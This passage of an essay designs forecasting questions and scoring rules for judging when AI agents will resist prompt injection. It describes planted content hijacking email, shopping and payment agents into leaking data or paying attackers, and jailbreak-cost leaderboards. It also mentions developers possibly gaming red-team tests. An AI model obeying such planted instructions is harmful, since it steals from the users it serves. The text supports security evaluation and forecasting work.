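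In August 2026, Miessler's *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm* still described "the first big AI hack" as a future event. In his scenario, attackers collect email addresses and other targets for months or years but wait to attack until most people have AI reading their messages. He expects that condition to become very likely in late 2026 or early 2027. Neither he nor Willison gave a probability for the attack itself, so it is unclear how much it should count against their forecasts if the attack doesn't happen.

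In April, the research company Gartner (2026) predicted that 15% of enterprise generative AI applications would have at least one major security incident a year by 2029, up from 3% in 2025. It also predicted that 25% would have at least five minor incidents a year by 2028, up from 9%. But the announcement did not define "major" or "minor". Gartner's examples of risks include an AI system disclosing data by mistake, so the incidents may not all be attacks. A company that improves its monitoring will also find more incidents, even if it is becoming more secure.

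Gartner (2026) predicted in an August forecast of AI security spending that, by 2029, over half of successful attacks on agents would exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections". This could mean attacks that use either method or only those that use both. Under either reading, the share could rise while the number of successful attacks fell.

*AI safety in a world of vulnerable machine learning systems*, a 2023 essay from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines success more carefully. It counts the problem of adversarial attacks as solved when attackers cannot practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. The problem could therefore count as solved even if an attacker could always trick a system into giving up 10% more in a trade. For people who expect transformative AI soon, the essay considered a solution unlikely within the next decade because the previous decade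 had brought so little progress.

Other well-known statements have no date. In one post, OpenAI says that a full solution to prompt injection is unlikely and that it expects to work on the problem "for years to come". David C warns that a wave of breaches may follow if developers put generative AI into most applications without designing for prompt injection. Willison (2025) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure" against these attacks. Schneier was describing August 2025, so a secure agent appearing in September would not have made his statement false.

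These warnings may all be correct, but they hardly narrow down when an agent will be secure enough for a particular job, because that level of security doesn't require a full solution.

### Wording that prevents a clear answer

The Manifold market used Carlini's explanation of "reliably withstand". A model qualifies only if no research paper shows how to break it, people "generally agree" that breaking it is hard, and it has been out for a while. Carlini added that the model need not be perfect, and gave Linux, Chrome and PDF viewers as examples of software that reliably withstands attacks. Yet researchers regularly publish ways to break Chrome, so Chrome would fail the first condition. Because of this conflict, two traders could agree about everything a model does and still expect the market to resolve differently.

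Some of this is easy to fix. "For a while" could become 180 days, and a vote by five named researchers could replace "people generally agree". Deciding what counts as breaking an open-weight model is harder, because anyone who downloads it can retrain it to ignore its safety rules. Rando and colleagues include such retraining among the things attackers of language models may be able to do. An open-weight model may never pass unless the criteria exclude such retraining.

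Question writers also need to specify how much effort the attacker may spend. Davies reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months, although testers could still break every system. Those models would have gone from failing to passing a test limited to one hour, but would still have failed a test with no time limit.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which announces a FAR.AI ranking, shows how to be more specific. FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an attack counted as a "universal" jailbreak if it produced detailed, relevant answers to at least 75% of the questions in one area of harm. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of the roughly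 1,500 attacks. Hundreds of attacks succeeded against each of the other two models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at less than $300 per jailbreak found. But FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks, so its ranking sets only a minimum standard. A question about whether a model can withstand determined attackers would need a harder test.

Many proposed questions ask whether a period will pass without a serious attack. But a quiet period may only mean that few people used the product, or that attackers are waiting, as in Miessler's scenario. If attackers hijack an agent once in a million tasks on average, and it performs 500,000 tasks in a year, it has a 61% chance of a year without a hijack. If its use then grows to 50 million tasks a year, attackers will hijack it about 50 times a year, though it is no less secure than before. A question about incidents should therefore set a minimum amount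 of use and ask for a rate.

The three example questions below are meant to avoid these problems. Each covers one of the jobs in the combined forecast, and an organiser could change the suggested dates and limits.

### A question about an adaptive test

> By 31 December 2030, will an independent test show, with 95% confidence, that skilled attackers can steal data from a publicly available email agent in fewer than 2% of scenarios?

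- The agent is on general sale. It reads one inbox and replies to existing contacts without asking its user to approve each message.
- The tester is a public body or non-profit that takes no money from the developer. It registers the test publicly before starting, and the developer cannot block the results.
- The tester buys the agent as an ordinary customer and uses the default settings, including any automatic switch to an older model.
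- The tester writes at least 300 new scenarios and does not show them to the developer beforehand.
- At least ten experienced teams take part. For each scenario, a team gets 200 attempts and $1,000 of computing, may use any automated attacker, and sees how the agent responds. It wins $5,000 if it succeeds.
- An attack succeeds if a marked piece of private data reaches the attackers, whether or not the agent tells its user.
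- The agent completes at least 80% of the same tasks when nobody attacks it.
- The answer is yes if the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of scenarios broken is below 2%. With 300 scenarios, attackers can break at most one. Only the first registered test of each version counts.
- The answer is no if at least one qualifying test takes place and no agent passes. If nobody runs such a test, the organiser cancels the question.

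The rule about first tests exists because repeated testing makes a lucky pass more likely. An agent with a true rate of exactly 2% would pass a single test only 1.7% of the time, but at least one of 20 independent tests 28% of the time. A developer could still release 20 slightly different versions, so the organiser should also count minor updates as the same version.

The question could wrongly resolve yes if a team finds a working attack and keeps it secret. A criminal might pay far more than $5,000 for an attack that works on thousands of inboxes. Developers could also forbid security testing in their terms of service, leaving testers to examine only agents whose developers expect them to pass. Cancelling the question if nobody runs a test avoids treating missing evidence as failure, but forecasters are then estimating the chance of a pass if somebody runs a test. The chance that somebody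 runs one should be a separate question.

The criteria do not name a benchmark, because its owner could change or retire it before 2030, as happened with Agent Red Teaming. They do fix the budget, but a thousand dollars will probably buy a much better automated attacker in 2030 than in 2027, so the test will become harder each year. That is reasonable for a forecast of real risk, since criminals will benefit from the same improvement, but it means that results from different years do not measure progress in the model alone.

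A developer might also try to recognise the tester's accounts and protect them more strictly than everyone else's. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to reduce emissions during laboratory tests. Buying accounts anonymously makes them harder to recognise. The 80% rule prevents an agent that refuses most work from passing.

Even a correct yes would address only one factor in the expected-loss formula, and it would not show whether the one failed scenario could affect thousands of users at once.

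### A question about losses

> In 2029, will attacks on shopping agents cost less than 0.03% of the money that those agents spend?

- A card network, financial regulator or central bank publishes the figures by 31 December 2030. Before 2029 begins, it commits to publishing them whatever they show.
- The figures cover at least $1 billion of card purchases in which an agent chose the product and paid for it. They exclude subscription renewals.
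- Losses include all payments that an outsider obtained by planting content for the agent to read, before any refunds. A payment still counts if the user approved it after the agent passed on false information.
- The publisher reports three amounts: confirmed losses from attacks (C), disputed payments whose cause is unknown (U), and total spending (V).
- The answer is yes if (C + U) / V is below 0.03%, and no if C / V is 0.03% or more. Otherwise the organiser cancels the question.

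For example, if agents spend $2 billion, the limit is $600,000. With $300,000 of confirmed losses and $200,000 of unexplained ones, the answer is yes even if attackers caused all the unexplained losses. If the unexplained losses are $500,000, the total could be above or below the limit, so the organiser cancels the question instead of guessing. The organiser also cancels it if the publisher doesn't release the figures in time.

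The main weakness here is that the published rate could miss hijacked purchases. A bank may mistake an agent that logs in as its user for the user, and so record a hijacked purchase as ordinary fraud. Agents that identify themselves probably come from more careful developers, so the published rate would cover the safer part of the market. A developer could also refund victims directly before they complain to their bank. To catch these cases, the publisher would need developers' refund records and an audit of a random sample of disputed payments.

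Changing what counts as a purchase could also give the wrong answer, so the criteria exclude subscription renewals, which involve almost no new decisions. Suppose attacks cost 0.05% of what agents spend on new purchases. If the publisher added equal spending on renewals, the reported rate would fall to 0.025% and the answer would change from no to yes.

A yes could be misleading even if nobody cheated. In the earlier example, where a shared payload hits 1,000 users about every 500 days, there is a 23% chance that even two years in a row would pass without such an attack. One good year is therefore not conclusive, however many purchases it includes, and forecasters should ask the same question again for 2030 and 2031.

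### A question about insurance

> On 31 December 2032, will businesses be able to buy affordable insurance for an agent that pays new suppliers without a person approving each payment?

- A licensed insurer in the US, the UK or the EU has sold the policy for at least a year and has at least 100 business customers for it.
- The policy explicitly covers theft caused by instructions planted in content that the agent reads.
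- It pays up to at least $1 million per business each year. Any cap on the insurer's total payments for a single attack is at least $50 million.
- It costs at most 0.1% of the money that the agent pays out.
- It doesn't require a person to approve payments, and the insurer cannot reject a claim because the agent obeyed the attacker.
- Neither the developer nor a government has agreed to cover the insurer's losses.
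- The insurer publishes the full policy, or an independent broker confirms every condition in writing. If neither does so by 31 March 2033, the answer is no.

The limit on price is essential because an insurer may cover a very risky agent if customers pay enough. But a low price can't show that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 10 million for critical actions. If the average invoice is $5,000 and an attacker steals all of it, the expected loss at that limit is a twentieth of a cent per invoice. At 100 times the risk, it is five cents. The insurer could easily spend more than that on paperwork, so an agent with the higher risk might cost the same to insure as one that meets the limit.

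Insurers can also misjudge a new risk. They raised cyber insurance prices sharply after ransomware claims jumped around 2020. An insurer with no experience of mass attacks on agents could similarly underestimate the risk, and the question would then resolve yes shortly before the losses arrived.

Insurers negotiate many policies in private, so a suitable one could exist without the organiser knowing. A policy can also look broader than it is, because an exclusion for "unauthorised instructions" elsewhere in the document may remove most of the cover. The broker therefore needs to read the full text and check that the insurer did not add an exclusion at renewal.

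A developer that wants the question to resolve yes could subsidise its customers' policies, or offer its own guarantee and call it insurance. The rule against covering the insurer's losses prevents the guarantee but not the subsidy. The organiser should therefore compare the 0.1% limit with the full premium the insurer receives, whoever pays it.

The answer may also be no for reasons unrelated to security. *5 Bold Predictions for AI Agent Security in 2027* (Jungco, 2026) lists gaps in cyber insurance among the risks experts expect next year. Insurers might exclude even safe agents because there is no record of past losses. Companies may also want a person to check every new supplier for tax or legal reasons, which would leave little demand for the policy.

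An organiser could use a bank's permission instead of an insurance policy, but the permission would need to appear in the bank's published terms, because banks are unhappy about some of the agents that already use their customers' accounts.

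## Scoring the forecasts

Traders on Manifold gave a 22% chance that a leading open-weight model would reliably resist attack by January 2026, and no such model appeared. This doesn't prove them wrong, because events with a 22% chance usually don't happen. But a forecast of 5% would have been better, and a scoring rule measures by how much.

If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, the two most common rules for yes-or-no questions are

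Brier score = (p − y)²

log score = ln p if the event happened, or ln(1 − p) if it didn't.

A perfect forecast has a Brier score and a log score of zero. Worse forecasts have higher Brier scores, up to 1, and lower log scores, without limit. The traders' forecast of 22% gets a Brier score of 0.22² = 0.048 and a log score of ln 0.78 = −0.25. A forecast of 5% would have scored 0.0025 and −0.05.

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98, but log scores of −2.3 and −4.6. A forecast of 0% gets a log score of minus infinity. Both rules are widely used. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and its rival Metaculus uses the log score (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*).

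### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance and reports p. The expected Brier score is

0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p² = (p − 0.3)² + 0.21,

which is lowest when p is 0.3. The expected log score, 0.3 ln p + 0.7 ln(1 − p), is also best at 0.3. Both rules are therefore proper.

Under some scoring rules that look reasonable, forecasters do best by misreporting their beliefs. For example, the penalty could be the absolute difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the event has a 30% chance would then have an expected penalty of 0.3(1 − p) + 0.7p = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is lowest when the forecast is 0%.

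### Scoring a whole range of dates

A forecast of when agents will be secure enough gives a probability for every possible deadline. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for all of them:

CRPS = ∫ (F(t) − 1{y ≤ t})² dt.

F(t) is the forecast chance that the event happens by time t, y is the time it happened, and 1{y ≤ t} is 1 from that time on and 0 before it. With yearly deadlines, the integral becomes a sum. The table compares two invented forecasters for an event that happens in 2030.

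| Deadline (end of year) | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Happened by then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 30% | 5% | No |
| 2028 | 55% | 15% | No |
| 2029 | 75% | 30% | No |
| 2030 | 90% | 50% | Yes |
| 2031 | 97% | 75% | Yes |
| 2032 | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| CRPS, in years (lower is better) | 0.97 | 0.43 | |
| Log score (higher is better) | −1.90 | −1.61 | |

The log score uses only the probability for 2030 itself, which was 15% for the first forecaster and 20% for the second. The second forecaster wins under both rules.

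The rules can also disagree. A third forecaster who gave 45% to 2029, 10% to 2030 and 45% to 2031 would have a CRPS of 0.41, slightly better than the second forecaster's, but a much worse log score of −2.30. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes a long argument over whether near misses should earn credit. Some statisticians think only the probability given to the true value should count, while weather forecasters have wanted credit for near misses. A company planning when to adopt agents would find a near miss useful, which favours the CRPS. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that proper rules may rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an organiser should choose the rule before seeing any results.

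The CRPS becomes infinite if a forecaster gives any probability to "never", as all three combined forecasts do, and the event then happens. An organiser can avoid this by scoring only the deadlines up to a fixed closing date.

### When nothing has happened yet

Most forecasts about agent security will still be open when somebody wants to score them. Medical researchers have the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still healthy, and they call it censoring. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, give versions of the usual scores for such cases. For a closing date c, the censored log score is

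ln f(y) if the event happened at time y, on or before c, or ln(1 − F(c)) if it hasn't happened by c.

Here f(y) is the probability the forecast assigned to the date the event happened. The combined forecast for private data assigned a 26% chance by the end of 2030. If no agent has met the limit by then, that forecast scores ln 0.74 = −0.30. A forecast of 60% would score −0.92.

This score does not depend on how a forecaster spread the remaining probability over later dates. Two people who gave the same 26% get the same score, even if one expected success in 2031 and the other in 2090. Jonkers and colleagues point out that no scoring rule can tell the two forecasts apart, because the observations so far would be the same whichever one was right.

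Several other rules for unfinished cases have flaws that matter here. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows that one adaptation of the CRPS is improper. If the event has happened, the rule penalises any doubt that it would have happened by each later date, including dates after the closing date. If the event hasn't happened, the rule scores the forecast only up to the closing date. A forecaster can therefore get a better score by claiming that if the event hasn't happened by the closing date, it will certainly happen the next day.

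| Rule for unfinished cases | Does it stay proper? |
|---|---|
| Censored log score | Yes, if the organiser scores every open question at a fixed closing date |
| Brier score or CRPS that stops at a fixed closing date | Yes, for deadlines up to that date |
| CRPS that stops only when the event hasn't happened | No |
| Brier score with extra weight on finished cases | Only under conditions that may fail when the event might never happen |
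| Scores with weights calculated from each forecast itself | Not reliably, and they can rank the true distribution last |

The extra weights in the fourth row make up for cases that closed early. Zobolas and colleagues found that the weights can favour forecasts of dates that are too early if some cases never finish and never formally close, because those cases drop out of the average. If the true chance that agents are still insecure is 74% and a tenth of all cases drop out this way, the best-scoring forecast is (74 − 10)/(100 − 10), or 71%. The censored log score can fail for the same reason, which is why the closing date matters.

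Jonkers and colleagues tested the last row's weights in four simulated settings. The true distribution should always rank first, but the log score ranked it second of five in three settings, and three other scores ranked it last in the fourth setting. With weights that didn't depend on the forecasts, the true distribution ranked first every time.

All these methods also assume that a question's closing date is unrelated to its outcome. Questions that close early because a developer forbade the test may break this assumption, so the organiser should publish the number of such questions with the scores.

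### Many deadlines but few events

The Manifold market had five deadlines, from January 2026 to January 2030. If no qualifying model appears by the last one, the traders will have an average Brier score of 0.38, while someone who said 10% every time will have 0.01. That difference should count as a single win because all five deadlines concern the same event.

With the log score, an organiser can update the score every year without this double counting if they score the traders' chance for each separate year. Five years without the event then give a total of about ln 0.17 = −1.77, the same as the censored log score for the traders' 83% by January 2030.

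Distinguishing skill from luck takes many separate events. Suppose 70% is the right forecast for each of n independent questions, and a rival always says 60%. The 70% forecaster's Brier score is 0.07 better when the event happens and 0.13 worse when it doesn't. The average advantage is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question,

with a standard deviation of 0.0917. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none, an organiser needs

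n = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 0.0917 / 0.01)² ≈ 520 questions.

With only 100 questions, the 60% forecaster would still come out ahead about 12% of the time.

Simulations give similar results. In Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a forecaster whose probabilities were wrong by 6.5 percentage points on average beat a perfect forecaster in about 24% of 50-question tournaments. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a former participant in a large forecasting study, suggests that about 100 questions are enough to tell consistently accurate people from lucky ones. That many may be enough when differences in skill are very large, but not for a difference of ten points.

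Related questions provide less information than independent ones. If questions come in groups of five, and the score differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the organiser needs three times as many questions, or about 1,560. The three example questions about an adaptive test, losses and insurance are far too few to show who is a good forecaster.

### Making false assurance cost more

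Wrongly declaring an agent secure can lead to thefts, while wrongly declaring it insecure only delays useful work. An obvious response is to multiply the Brier score by nine whenever the agent turns out to be insecure. But someone who believes there is a 70% chance that it is secure would then minimise

0.7(1 − p)² + 9 × 0.3p²

by reporting 21%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) explains the general problem: a proper score becomes improper when somebody multiplies it by a weight that varies with the outcome.

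A better method is to weight by decision threshold. Suppose a company uses an agent only if the forecast chance that it is secure is above q. Its loss is q if it uses an insecure agent and 1 − q if it avoids a secure one. A company for which a theft is nine times as bad as waiting therefore has a threshold of 90%. Gneiting and Raftery describe Schervish's theorem that proper scoring rules for yes-or-no questions amount to a weighted sum of these losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights every threshold equally.

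Giving more weight to high thresholds makes false assurance more expensive without rewarding dishonesty. If the weight is proportional to q, the penalty can be written as

2p³ if the agent is insecure, or 1 − 3p² + 2p³ if it is secure.

Under this rule, a 90% forecast that an agent is secure gets a penalty of 1.46 if the agent is insecure, while a 10% forecast gets 0.97 if the agent is secure. The Brier score would be 0.81 in both cases. If a forecaster believes the chance is r but reports p, the expected penalty is 2p³ + r(1 − 3p²). Its slope is 6p(p − r), so the penalty is lowest when the forecaster reports the chance they believe, p = r.

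Weights that rise faster penalize false assurances more heavily relative to false alarms. If the weight is proportional to qᵏ, the score penalizes a completely confident false assurance k + 1 times as much as a completely confident false alarm. Setting k to 8 would give the ninefold difference, but the score would then barely distinguish a forecast of 10% from one of 40%. Setting k to 1 is a reasonable compromise when companies have different thresholds.

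Thresholds also help answer a question from a Metaculus reader, who asked whether a difference too small to detect in 100 questions matters at all. Forecasts of 60% and 70% lead a company to the same decision if its threshold is 90%, but to opposite decisions if its threshold is 65%.

An organiser can also give some dates more weight than others. *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) puts weights inside the CRPS integral, which keeps the score proper. For example, doubling the weight of deadlines before 2031 would suit companies that have to decide soon. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) presents scores that allow for unequal losses from errors as well as a focus on chosen values.

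### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Proper scoring rules assume that forecasts do not affect the outcome, but forecasts about agent security might. If a respected forecaster says agents will soon be secure, more companies may give them access to money, which will attract more attackers. A pessimistic forecast may instead persuade developers to add limits.

Suppose the chance that an agent meets a limit by 2030 is 28% minus 0.4 times the published forecast. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 20%, because 0.28 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.2. Its expected Brier score is 0.160. But if the forecaster publishes 27%, the chance falls to about 17%, and the expected score improves to 0.152. Exaggerating improves the score because it makes failure more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

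Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem in every case. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common. For yes-or-no questions, they show how to design rules under which the report with the best expected score is as close to honest as an organiser wants, provided the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome. They also prove that this is impossible for questions with more than two outcomes, such as a forecast that covers many dates.

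Any one forecast probably has little effect on agent security today, but it would have more if insurers or regulators began to base rules on a published forecast date. Oesterheld and colleagues found that prediction markets lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts, presumably because no single trader controls the price. A market with only seven traders offers less of this protection.

### What can partly make up for the missing results

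An organiser can ask many questions about short-term indicators that resolve within months, such as whether a browser maker will switch on limits between websites by default. Forecasts on these questions also have less time to affect their own outcomes. Producing enough questions is now feasible. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them a few months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were sound and about 95% of the answers were right.

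The agents had difficulty confirming that an event had not happened if it would have received little publicity. Thefts through hijacked agents would probably often go unpublicized, so people would need to check those answers. Questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved no, so a forecaster could do well on many indicators just by knowing that institutions are slow.

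It is also unclear whether success on indicators carries over to forecasts many years ahead. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate on AI questions one year ahead as people who expected this later. Indicator scores can identify careless forecasters, but they may not show whose long-range view is right.

Indicators may be more useful for improving forecasts. When Bosse and colleagues had an AI system answer three to five smaller questions before each main one, its average Brier score on 500 questions improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The improvement appeared in 94% of resampled sets, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

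An organiser could ask conditional questions, such as how likely a limit is to be met by 2032 if leading agents enforce payment limits by the end of 2028, and how likely if they don't. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) show in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that such a question is guaranteed to have a correct answer if the condition captures every way the forecast affects the outcome.

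Ordinary scoring rules can still reward dishonesty. Suppose a forecaster is sure that agents without payment limits will fail, but unsure how agents with them will do. The forecaster could discourage companies from adopting limits by publishing a falsely gloomy forecast for agents that have them. Only the forecast for agents without limits would then be scored, and it would receive an excellent score. Boeken and colleagues show that in some decision problems, the organiser can prevent this by basing part of the score on how well the decision turns out. A simpler precaution is to keep the forecasts secret until the companies have decided.

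A raw score depends on how hard the questions were, so it needs a simple baseline for comparison. In Bosse and colleagues' set, 29% of the events happened, so forecasting 29% every time would have given a Brier score of about 0.207. The best AI model scored 0.134. For agent security, the base rate for a fix becoming the default in common tools gives about a 20% chance by the end of 2030. If the combined model can't beat base-rate forecasts like this one over many questions, its extra steps haven't improved accuracy.

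The organiser should subtract the baseline's score rather than divide by it. Gneiting and Raftery warn that the usual ratios, called skill scores, are generally improper, although forecasters gain less from misreporting their beliefs as the number of forecasts grows. On a single question with a 20% baseline, dividing by the baseline's Brier score penalises an error of the same size 16 times as heavily if the event doesn't happen as if it does, so someone who believed the chance was 50% would get the best expected score by reporting about 6%.

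**Scoring forecasters against each other.** Subtracting the other forecasters' average score from each person's own score doesn't encourage misreporting, because nobody can change the others' scores by misreporting. Awarding a prize for first place can encourage it. If five people believe the chance of an event is 30% and all report it, each expects a fifth of the prize on average. One who reports 0% instead has a 70% chance of winning the whole prize.

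An organiser could also score people immediately by how well they predict the group's median forecast. This gives quick results but rewards shared mistakes. On the revenue question in Epoch AI's survey, for example, this method would have given the best scores to people who shared the group's large underestimate.

### A scoring scheme

The following scheme combines the methods that work best for a subject with few events and long waits.

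1. Forecasters cover the three jobs in the combined model: purchases, private data and critical actions. For each job, they divide 100% among "already met", each year from 2027 to 2036, and "later or never". Every entry must be at least 0.5%, so that no log score is infinite.
2. The organiser publishes only the group's median and keeps individual forecasts secret until the closing date.
3. The closing dates are the end of 2030 and the end of 2036, and the second score replaces the first. Because an agent has to meet the limit for a full year, the organiser waits another year before calculating each score.
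4. The main score is the censored log score minus the baseline's score.
5. A second score adds up the threshold-weighted penalties for all the yearly deadlines up to the closing date. Companies deciding whether to use agents should look at this one.
6. Forecasters also answer about 100 indicator questions a year, spread over many products and developers. After five years this gives roughly the 520 needed to detect a ten-point difference, or fewer in effect if the questions are related. The organiser reports these results separately.
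7. Conditional questions are for advice only and don't affect the prizes.
8. Prizes rise in proportion to the main score, with no bonus for first place.

The table applies the two scores to a single deadline, the end of 2030, for private data.

| Forecast | Log score minus baseline, if not met | Log score minus baseline, if met | Weighted penalty, if not met | Weighted penalty, if met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
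| Baseline, 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| Combined model, 26% | −0.08 | +0.26 | 0.04 | 0.83 |
| An optimist, 60% | −0.69 | +1.10 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

This single result would be weak evidence of anyone's skill. Even if the combined model's 26% forecast is exactly right, the optimist has a 26% chance of scoring better than the model.
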